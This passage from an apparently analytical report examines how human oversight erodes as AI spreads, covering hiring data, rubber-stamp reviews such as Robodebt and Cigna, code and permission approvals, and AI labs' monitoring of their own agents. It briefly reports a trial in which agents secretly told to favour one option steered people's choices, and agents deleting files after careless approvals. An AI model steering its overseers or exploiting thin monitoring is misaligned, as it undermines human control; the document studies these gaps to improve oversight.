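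French data show a similar pattern. The Banque de France reported in October 2026, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Both can be true because hiring changes much faster than headcount. If a company of 1,000 people hires 40 young workers instead of the usual 50, it has cut youth hiring by 20%, but its headcount at the end of the year is 1% lower than it would have been. Some young people might also have started on temporary contracts instead, so their jobs were created but with less security, and perhaps less freedom to refuse.

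In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause. AI may still have had an effect, since comparing exposed and unexposed jobs can't detect a loss that both share. But there is no particular reason to attribute a shortage of jobs to AI in occupations that hardly use it.

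A study of Denmark by Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found even less. They linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. Chicago Policy Review quotes their conclusion that effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, with any larger than 2% ruled out. This is strong evidence that AI had not yet harmed people who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about people who never got one, because a survey of workers can't include them. The study also looked at whole workplaces, where missing hires would eventually reduce total hours, but as in France, the reduction could be too small to notice at first.

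The studies' findings differ less than their headlines suggest. In the United States and France, employment has weakened for young people in occupations exposed to AI, at least partly because employers hired fewer of them. It is less certain that AI is the cause. Nobody has shown a large fall in the total number of jobs.

### Other reasons to stop hiring

Rising interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023, and ChatGPT came out during that rise, in November 2022. When borrowing is expensive, companies postpone expansion, and cancelling a trainee programme costs less than dismissing experienced staff. Any study that only compares hiring before and after ChatGPT's release will therefore mix the effects of the two.

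Many companies had also hired too many people. Technology firms expanded rapidly during the pandemic, when demand for online services soared, and then cut back. An unusually high number of hires in 2021 makes a poor baseline, for the same reason that an unusually low number of MRSA cases made a poor target for the hospital in Taunton. If a company usually hired 100 graduates a year, but hired 200 in 2021 and 80 in 2024, its shortfall in 2024 was 20 compared with a usual year and 120 compared with 2021.

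In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to rule out both explanations. They compared jobs within the same company, which removes any effect of higher interest rates that all its young staff share. They also found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms and computing occupations, where over-hiring had been worst. Neither step is conclusive. Higher rates could still hit a company's exposed jobs harder than its others, for instance if the company cancels new software projects but still needs door staff.

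By the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve had cut its rate to below 4%, and companies had had three years to reduce their surplus staff. If interest rates or over-hiring were the main reason for the gap for young workers, it should have started to close. Instead it grew from 16% to 19%, assuming the two figures are comparable. Hiring can take a long time to recover, so this is only moderate evidence that AI is the main reason.

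Some jobs may also have moved abroad. If a company hires junior staff in Poland or India instead of Ohio, American payroll data show fewer hires, but people still do the work and make the decisions. Graduates in Ohio lose job opportunities, though total human influence may be unchanged. An analyst studying disempowerment therefore has to look beyond one country's records, which few of the available datasets allow.

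Expectations about AI could also keep jobs from being created. A manager who believes software will do the work next year may freeze hiring now. AI is then a cause of the missing post even though no software has taken over the tasks, and the remaining staff have to do more. If the software turns out worse than expected, the company can start hiring again, so these posts may be easier to recover than those that depend on skills the company has already lost.

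### Adverts, payrolls and hiring plans

Job adverts show a drop in hiring early, because an employer usually stops advertising before its workforce shrinks. They also describe the work, so a researcher can see whether the remaining junior posts still involve any judgement. But the number of adverts can differ from the number of jobs. One advert may be for thirty people, another may stay online for months when the employer doesn't intend to hire anyone, and some jobs go to internal candidates without an advert.

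Fewer adverts can also mean that fewer people are leaving. About 3% of American workers quit their jobs each month in early 2022, compared with about 2% in 2025. At those rates, a company of 1,000 people that replaced everyone who quit would have needed 30 replacements a month in early 2022 and 20 in 2025. Its adverts would have fallen by a third even though it cut no posts. An analyst should therefore compare adverts with departures before concluding that any posts are missing.

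The US government's monthly survey of job openings avoids some of these problems by asking employers directly. It counts an opening only if the work exists, the employer is recruiting from outside, and someone could start within 30 days. It therefore excludes any job that an employer has decided not to open. The survey also reports openings by industry, not occupation, so it can't distinguish openings for trainee accountants from openings for their managers.

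Payroll data show who was working. If they identify individuals, researchers can count hires and departures separately, by age and occupation, and see whether a company is hiring fewer junior workers while its total headcount stays level. The data can't show why junior hiring fell or how many people the company had meant to hire. They may also leave out contractors, and a provider such as ADP has records only from its own clients.

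The type of official record also matters. In May 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California's employment department to build a dashboard of AI's effects on jobs from unemployment insurance data, according to the California Assembly committee. Unemployment claims would be a poor basis for it, because a graduate who has never had a job generally can't file one. The wage records that employers file for the same program would be much better, because fewer new names would appear in them if employers hired fewer first-time workers.

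Hiring plans come closest to a record of the jobs that were never created. If a company's board approves 40 junior hires in January and the company makes only ten, the plan gives a baseline that the employer set itself, before anyone was arguing about AI. Managers often ask for more people than they expect to get, so an approved plan is better evidence than a request. A company may still fall short of an approved plan for ordinary reasons, such as losing a customer.

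Companies rarely publish such plans, but executives sometimes describe them. In May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI could replace 30% of the company's roughly 26,000 back-office roles within five years, or about 7,800 jobs, and that IBM would slow or pause hiring for those roles. Layoff notices would not include the posts IBM left vacant. Plans also change. In early 2026, IBM said it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States, so a 2023 estimate of 7,800 lost jobs would have needed revising.

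A plan can also stop recording the loss once managers stop asking for jobs they expect to be refused. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff that teams had to show why AI couldn't do the work before asking for more people. Under a rule like that, the company might reject 30 requests in the first year, which someone could count. By the third year, it might reject none because managers no longer make them, and the plan would match the number of hires exactly. The absence of rejections would then be as ambiguous as the absence of vetoes in New Haven.

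Public bodies are easier to follow, because many governments publish the number of posts that each department may fill. After the retirements, the benefits office's list would show two vacant caseworker posts. If the finance ministry later removed both posts from the list, the office would appear fully staffed again, so an analyst would have to keep the older lists and compare them. A new office that relied on software from its first day would never have had any caseworker posts on its list.

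## Which human reviews have been dropped or become a formality?

An organisation that employs fewer people has fewer people to check its work. It can respond by removing a review, as the benefits office did when its supervisor stopped rereading refusals. Or it can keep the review as a formality, giving reviewers so little time that they approve almost everything.

Removing a review usually leaves a trace, because someone has to rewrite a procedure or change a setting, and the number of completed reviews drops to zero. When a review becomes a formality, the records look the same as before, including the signatures. Nobody involved has much reason to point out the change. A reviewer is unlikely to volunteer that she has stopped reading the cases, and her employer can still tell customers and regulators that a person checks every one. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply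 the title term to claims that a system has a "human in the loop" when there is no evidence that the human has any effect.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that a badly designed review can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. To reduce harm, a reviewer must be able to recognise an error and act on it, and a count of completed reviews doesn't measure either ability.

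### Robodebt and Cigna

Australia removed a human check from its welfare system in 2016. Officials had long compared the income people reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. When the two didn't match, an officer looked into the case and could ask employers for payslips before claiming a debt. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, software raised the query instead. If the person didn't supply other evidence, the software spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

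Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. An officer with her payslips would have spotted the mistake in minutes.

The number of queries rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, so a count of compliance activity would have risen hugely while officers checked a much smaller share of cases. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so few people learned of the rulings. The government conceded the point in the Federal Court in November 2019. In 2021, a judge of that court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion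 from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission described Robodebt as crude, cruel, unfair and illegal.

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were signing off on claim rejections selected by software. The software picked out claims in which the treatment was not on a list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that rejecting a batch of 50 claims took ten seconds.

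Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine claims, and that it denied nobody care because it took place after treatment. One second may well be enough to confirm that a treatment is missing from a list, but not to judge whether a particular patient needed it, which is the main reason to involve a doctor. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a class action over the system proceed, without deciding whether the reviews were lawful.

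Anyone who received a Robodebt letter could see how the agency had calculated the debt, or at least ask. Cigna's rejections had a doctor's approval, and only internal company records showed how long the doctor had spent on them.

### Time, queues and first opinions

A very short time per case, like Cigna's figure, can prove that nobody read the file, but longer times are harder to interpret because a caseworker can leave a claim open while doing something else. Averages can also mislead. If caseworkers spend ten minutes on one claim in ten and two seconds on each of the others, the average is about a minute, which might look reasonable for a simple claim. An analyst needs the whole distribution of times, and should expect them to fall somewhat as people gain experience.

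Queue length has a similar problem. A long queue suggests that reviewers are under pressure, but a short one may mean that they approve everything on sight. If the number of claims per caseworker doubles and the queue stays empty, either the caseworkers had plenty of spare time before or they now spend less time on each claim. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, therefore proposes considering queue length alongside the median review time and the time a competent reviewer would need.

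Ghanem also wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office do this for 1,000 claims and disagree with the software on 80. After seeing its suggestions, they keep their own answer on only ten. The override rate is 1%, but they initially disagreed on 8% of claims. Whether the 70 changed answers are a problem depends on who was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes how to measure the harmful changes by counting the cases in which a reviewer dropped a correct first answer after seeing a wrong one from the machine.

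Asking caseworkers to record their own decision before they see the software's, and counting how often the two differ, is probably the most informative indicator that an office can build into its normal work, but it takes more of the caseworkers' time. A caseworker in a hurry might enter "grant" for every claim without thinking, which would produce plenty of disagreement. After a few years she might also learn to predict the software's answer, and we could then infer little from a low rate of disagreement about whether she has a view of her own.

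### Overrides and errors

Ghanem proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. The comparison matters because very different situations can produce the same number of overrides. In this table, the office decides 10,000 claims in each case:

| Situation | Wrong suggestions | Wrong ones changed | Right ones changed | Overrides | Errors caught |
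|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 50% |
| Better software, same attention | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Same software, less attention | 400 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 25% |
| Better software, poor judgement | 200 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 20% |

Overrides fall from 200 to 100 in each of the last three rows. The measured error rate shows whether the software has improved, so it distinguishes inattentive caseworkers from attentive ones with better software. It can't distinguish attentive caseworkers from those with poor judgement, because both groups have the same software and override rate. To tell these two groups apart, an analyst has to check which suggestions the caseworkers changed.

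The estimate of the error rate also has to be fairly precise. Suppose experienced staff decide 500 claims without seeing the software's suggestions, then conclude that 20 of the suggestions (4%) were wrong. The true error rate could plausibly be between about 2.6% and 6.1%. If caseworkers override 1% of suggestions, and every suggestion they override is wrong, they could be catching between 16% and 38% of the errors.

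People also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested this with people who searched images for a target. The rarer the target, the larger the share they missed, and in one test they missed more than half when 10% of the images contained it. Pooling several people's answers usually reduced mistakes, but it didn't reduce the misses when targets were that rare. So if the office's software improves and errors fall from 400 to 200, caseworkers who are trying just as hard may catch 80 of them instead of 100. The missing 20 overrides would be a real loss of checking.

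### Software changes that nobody reads

Programmers keep unusually good records of review. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, anyone who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and the site records who commented on it, who approved it and when someone merged it into the project. Many pull requests now come from AI coding agents, which write and submit code themselves.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents. Projects differ greatly in how much they review, so this figure alone doesn't show that human checking has collapsed. Within projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' requests had no review, compared with 35% of the people's.

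Many of those reviews came from other AI systems. The paper's figures imply that 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's had a recorded review by a human. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed test. Excluding those and other automated commands, people wrote about 0.43 comments per pull request from an agent and 0.74 per pull request from a person. These counts still include remarks like "thanks". A missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a programmer can read an agent's code on her own computer before she submits it.

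Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that human review of agent-written code had increased. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that programmers merged had no human review, but by early 2026 this had dropped to about 14%, roughly the rate for changes written by people. They also found that for 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author checking her own work.

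Having a reviewer doesn't guarantee careful review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code over about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

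The typical wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think this is because requests spent longer in a queue. If so, the longer wait is not evidence that reviewers became more thorough.

Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation for the rise in approvals, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would also have had less to comment on if the agents had started writing better code, and the agents did receive updates during the period. They acknowledge that they didn't directly measure the code's quality, so they had the equivalent of an override rate without an error rate. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approvals rose with experience, but it used the same collection of pull requests and so isn't independent confirmation.

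Other evidence suggests that reviewers put more work into AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people did 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer attention, or worse code that needed more correction. These findings could all be true if more of the agents' work now gets a human reviewer but experienced reviewers look at each piece less closely.

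### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for instance to run a command or open a file. If a person approves a request carelessly, the agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate would be fine if 97% of the requests were harmless, and Anthropic thinks most probably are. It therefore also ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and one of the permission requests was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

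The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people at work may do better. But surveys also suggest that many approvals are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that only 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The actions included reading sensitive files and running destructive commands.

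Developers who checked the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful about its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and also get more approval requests. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did. The sample wasn't representative, and people may not remember their own habits accurately, but a company would probably be wrong to assume that developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully.

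Some approval requests don't give the user enough information to judge what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with people's files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. A user who approves such a request has not really reviewed the agent's action.

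### Experiments on over-reliance

Experiments can show whether people defer to a machine when it is wrong, because the researchers know the right answer. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes three such experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, with more than 1,300 participants. People solved reasoning problems either alone or with a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to give some wrong answers. Compared with people working alone, participants who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

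On these figures, someone who consults the chatbot does better on average if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. Deferring to a good system can therefore be sensible for the user, but it makes her nearly useless as a check on that system. Participants overruled wrong answers far more often when they received immediate feedback and a reward for accuracy. A caseworker usually gets neither, and she may never learn which refusals were mistakes.

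Override rates also depend on how much work an override takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If the benefits office requires a written justification for an override but only one click to accept a suggestion, its override rate will partly reflect caseworkers' reluctance to write justifications.

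People sometimes defer to AI too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the American public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time and cadets at West Point 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. So a high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either.

Professional expertise reduces over-reliance on AI but doesn't eliminate it. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, after ten correct ones that built trust, so these figures can't be applied directly to a hospital. *LLM Judges Verify Presence,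 Not Absence* (2026) cites another study, in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

Most of these experiments cover a single session and show little about how reliance develops. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) examined repeated use, but only over seven tasks. The 56 participants, mostly engineering students, answered questions about short videos and then inspected an answer they believed came from an AI system. After each task, they said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar one, use it but check the result, or delegate the task fully. They chose checking in 58.7% of cases and full delegation in 12.2%.

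Participants' odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each task, after adjusting for how much they trusted the system. From the first task to the seventh, that compounds to about 3.3 times the original odds, although the uncertainty ranges from almost no change to a ninefold increase. Trust showed no such trend. If this holds up, an office that regularly asked its caseworkers how much they trusted the software could miss that they were becoming more willing to stop checking it.

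The participants only said what they would do, and it is easier to promise to check than to keep checking. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose, but have not yet tried, recording what people actually do during a task, including how much of it they hand over, what they inspect and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. Such a record could show that a caseworker opened two payslips before accepting a suggestion, which no one could tell from her final decision alone.

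### Reviews that deserved to go

When Anthropic removed a human review, it argued that keeping a review that catches nothing wastes time and gives people false confidence. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on many of its plans have by default sent the agent's actions to an automated check instead of asking the user to approve them. In a test with 1,053 testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

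In the test, the human reviewers refused only six commands that the automated check let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and gains if agents can work longer without interruption, but it published figures that others can try to reproduce. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

The result is consistent with a review of more than a hundred studies, cited by Wilson and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the people, adding people tended to make the results worse. A manager who wants to drop a human review could reasonably start with this finding, but would still need evidence about that particular review.

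The benefits office could test whether caseworkers' reviews improve decisions by having experienced staff decide 2,000 past claims without seeing the software's suggestions or the caseworkers' decisions. If these staff find that the software was wrong on 80 claims, the office can count how many of those the caseworkers corrected, and how many other claims they changed from right to wrong. If they corrected three and got two wrong, the review barely improved accuracy. If they corrected 30 and got two wrong, the review was worth keeping, even though they changed only 1.6% of the claims.

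A low count of corrections proves very little without this comparison. Even if caseworkers missed every mistake, the fault may lie in how the office runs the review. Cigna's doctors could hardly have caught much in 1.2 seconds, but that is at least as much a reason to give them more time as to remove them.

Such a test would also miss some of a review's benefits. Software suppliers may take more care if they know that someone will check, and Agarwal and colleagues note that code review also spreads knowledge of the code within a team. A sample of 2,000 ordinary claims would be unlikely to include the rare disaster that justified the review. To test whether the review makes suppliers more careful, the office could drop it for some randomly chosen types of claim and see whether the software's error rate on them rises over the next year or two.

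Ghanem argues that when the volume is high and mistakes are reversible, auditing a sample afterwards works better than approving each action. Suppose caseworkers have 10,000 minutes. If they spend one minute on each of 10,000 claims and catch 10% of the 400 errors, they correct 40. If they spend 20 minutes on each of 500 claims, they might catch 18 of the roughly 20 errors in that sample. The audit corrects fewer mistakes directly, but if half of those 18 come from one faulty rule, fixing that rule would prevent about 200 errors a year. If the errors have nothing in common, checking every claim is better, even at one minute each.

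Replacing human reviewers with an automated check can also change which mistakes get through. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI systems used to check clinical notes were much worse at noticing missing information than wrong information. The doctors in the study it cites missed many errors of both kinds, at about the same rate. A hospital that replaced its doctors with such a checker might catch more errors overall but still miss that a note leaves out the patient's allergy.

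## What do AI companies' own figures show?

AI companies have handed more of their own work to AI than most employers have, and some publish figures about it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Much of this work goes to AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks with little help. AI research has therefore become the most closely tracked case of people giving up work, checks and decisions. The companies choose what to count and what to publish, which is an obvious weakness in the figures.

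### Work, review and decisions

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gathers many of these figures. It defines "handoff" as a company gradually passing all of its AI research and development to its own agents, and divides this into three parts. Agents can do the work, such as writing code or producing training data. They can review other agents' work for quality and for signs of harmful behaviour. They can also make decisions, either choosing which experiments to run or authorising steps that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model.

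The benefits office has handed over part of the work, because software suggests the outcomes. It would hand over review if a second program checked those suggestions instead of the caseworkers. It would hand over decisions if software chose which rules to change or approved its own next version. An office could automate all of its work and most of its reviews while people still set the rules.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies are roughly in that position. Agents do most of the work and a fast-growing share of the review, but people still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions.

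To describe how far a task has moved from people to AI, the report uses six automation levels (AL) from a scale that the research group Epoch AI proposed in June 2026:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People work without AI |
| AL1 and AL2 | AI gives more limited help |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and people make the choices and put the parts together |
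| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of the task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 | AI works with no human involvement |

### Claude "leads" 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) contains the best-known figures on this scale. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely.

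Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as wanting to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Anthropic had other reasons to publish. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown days earlier, and a high figure makes that call more urgent. By November the company had filed to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a high figure for different reasons.

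A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the automation level.

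Claude therefore rated how much of the work it does itself, and close direction is hard to distinguish from supervision. If it had rated a tenth of all the work AL4 instead of AL3, the headline figure would have been 36% instead of 26%. But slightly more generous ratings can't explain a rise from less than 1% to 26%, so the rise is probably real, provided that Anthropic used the same rating method for both months.

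When a task moves from AL3 to AL4, some human decisions disappear. A researcher who used to choose the settings for each of 20 test runs might now ask the AI for the best settings and approve its answer, which replaces 20 small decisions with one. Whether she has lost anything depends on what she can still do about a bad answer. If she could repeat the 20 runs herself, this is ordinary delegation.

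The 26% is good evidence about small decisions but hardly any evidence about large ones. Pistillo and colleagues therefore infer too much in their summary when they take it to mean that companies are increasingly handing off decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. By definition, people still approve the output at AL4, and they acknowledge later in the report that the most consequential decisions remain in human hands.

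An average can also understate how far automation has gone in one area, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. Suppose a company has four lines of research with 25 tasks each, and reports that AI leads 26% of the tasks. If those 26 tasks are spread evenly, people closely direct most steps in every line. If 25 of them belong to the same line, AI runs that whole line and people only supervise and approve.

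Figures on code are even less informative about control. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Earlier in the year the figure was 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That share can't rise much further, but human control over the code could still shrink a great deal or stay the same. OpenAI's researchers were using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in November, which also measures how much work the agents did.

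The evidence about decisions comes mostly from single cases. Pistillo and colleagues describe a project at Anthropic in which agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction. They also cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which people worked with agents secretly instructed to favour one option, and chose that option 86% of the time. This figure needs a comparison, because people would sometimes have chosen that option anyway, about half the time if there were only two options and they had no preference. The trial still gives reason to doubt that people who approve an agent's proposal have always made the decision themselves.

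### Fifty transcripts a week

Automated monitors scan transcripts of what Anthropic's agents have done. They flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to a person. A separate system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions, or at least 20,000.

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from the company's statement that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. If 100,000 flags are 0.2% of the total, agents produce 50 million transcripts a week. If they are 0.1%, the total is 100 million. The share that people read is then between

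50 / 100,000,000 = 0.00005%

and

50 / 50,000,000 = 0.0001%

People read between one in two million and one in a million transcripts, according to a calculation that covers only the internal platform Anthropic's staff use most. Elsewhere the report gives a more cautious figure, "less than 0.01%", which is a limit 100 times the top of that range.

Pistillo and colleagues also inferred from what OpenAI published in March 2026 that the company escalated 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding agents' records for review, at least ten times Anthropic's share. The two shares don't show which company is more careful, because OpenAI's figure is several months older, covers only coding, and counts a different kind of record.

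Each transcript probably covers a fairly short piece of work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, which comes to about 5 million agent-hours a week, or three to six minutes for each of the 50 to 100 million transcripts. This is a rough estimate, because the agent and transcript counts may not cover exactly the same agents. If it is about right, an agent's work on one large project could fill hundreds of transcripts.

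The 50 transcripts are the ones that reach dedicated safety reviewers. They don't include what engineers read in their ordinary work, such as code an agent has just written or a plan they send back. This everyday supervision is common, since most of Anthropic's research is at AL3, where by definition people direct the AI closely. Anthropic also found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and there would be no reason for this wait if nobody looked at the agents' work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the company's new bottleneck.

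Reviews can be careless even when there is a queue for them, though, and the company's figures don't distinguish an engineer who studies a change for an hour from one who just clicks "approve". According to The Next Web, an automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code, so an engineer may reasonably feel that a change has already been checked.

### When the denominator explodes

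The share of transcripts that people read is tiny mainly because the number of transcripts is enormous. Take a company, with invented figures, whose agents become far more active over two years:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts per week | 100,000 | 50 million |
| Transcripts that people read | 20 | 50 |
| Share | 0.02% | 0.0001% |

People now read 50 transcripts a week, two and a half times as many as before, but the share of transcripts they read has fallen to 1/200 of its earlier level. An analyst who applied the old rate to the new total would expect 10,000 reviews a week and wrongly conclude that 9,950 had stopped.

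The merged benefits office also had a falling share and a rising total, but its extra claims came from real people who would have applied anyway. Here, the machines generate the extra items to review. If an agent that used to do a job alone starts dividing it among 30 sub-agents, each with its own transcript, the number of transcripts rises about thirtyfold. The share that people read falls accordingly, even if the work and the reviewers have not changed.

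Pistillo and colleagues warn that any ratio between humans and AI is likely to be inflated from now on. They give the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, which OpenAI solved with about 10,000 agents in 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). A person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through them, but nobody has to, because a computer can check the finished proof. Pistillo and colleagues nevertheless list the "less than 0.01%" among their key takeaways, where a reader could easily mistake it for a collapse in human effort.

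If people needed ten minutes for each transcript, reading all 50 million would take more than 200,000 full-time staff, so that was never going to happen. Reading 10,000 would take about 42 people, which a large AI company could afford. Whether 9,950 reviews are missing therefore depends on how many the company ought to carry out, which can't be worked out from the old rate.

The falling share of transcripts that people review still matters, because the number of problems may grow with the number of transcripts. If one transcript in ten million contains something serious that the automated monitors miss, this happens about once every two years at 100,000 transcripts a week, and five times a week at 50 million. Over the same growth, the company in the example has gone from 20 human reviews to 50.

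Reading more transcripts would be of limited help. By the rule of three, if people read 300 transcripts chosen at random and found no problem, there could still be up to 500,000 bad ones among the week's 50 million. To rule out a rate above one in a million, they would have to read 3 million without finding any. The 50 that people read at Anthropic also aren't a random sample, because the monitors select the most worrying cases. That is a sensible way to catch problems, but it can't be used to estimate how many the monitors miss. Testing reviewers with planted errors would be more informative.

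An analyst who wants to know whether people are doing less should start with the number of human reviews and the hours they take. To calculate a rate, she should choose a denominator that agents can't inflate, such as the number of decisions to start a large training run or release a model. Splitting jobs among sub-agents doesn't increase that number. If people made a real choice in 18 of 20 such decisions one year and in 9 of 20 the next, that would be much better evidence of a loss than any percentage of transcripts.

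### Oversight needed, achieved and possible

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March, offer a framework for the harder question of how much checking there ought to be. In their definition, people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. They separate the oversight that a company needs ("demand") from what it achieves and from what it would be able to achieve ("capacity"). The quantity that matters most is

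oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose the benefits office needs 600 hours of checking a month. Its caseworkers have 450 hours available for it but spend only 300, which leaves a gap of 300 hours. Hiring more caseworkers would cover the 150 hours the office lacks staff for. Caseworkers don't do the other 150 hours even though they have the time, perhaps because managers reward speed.

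Automation can move all of these quantities in either direction. AI needs less checking if it makes fewer mistakes, and it leaves detailed logs that make checking easier. It can also free researchers from routine work, giving them more time to check. But it produces much more to check, and if it speeds up progress, each decision may have larger consequences. Researchers who no longer do hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors, and a company may employ fewer of them.

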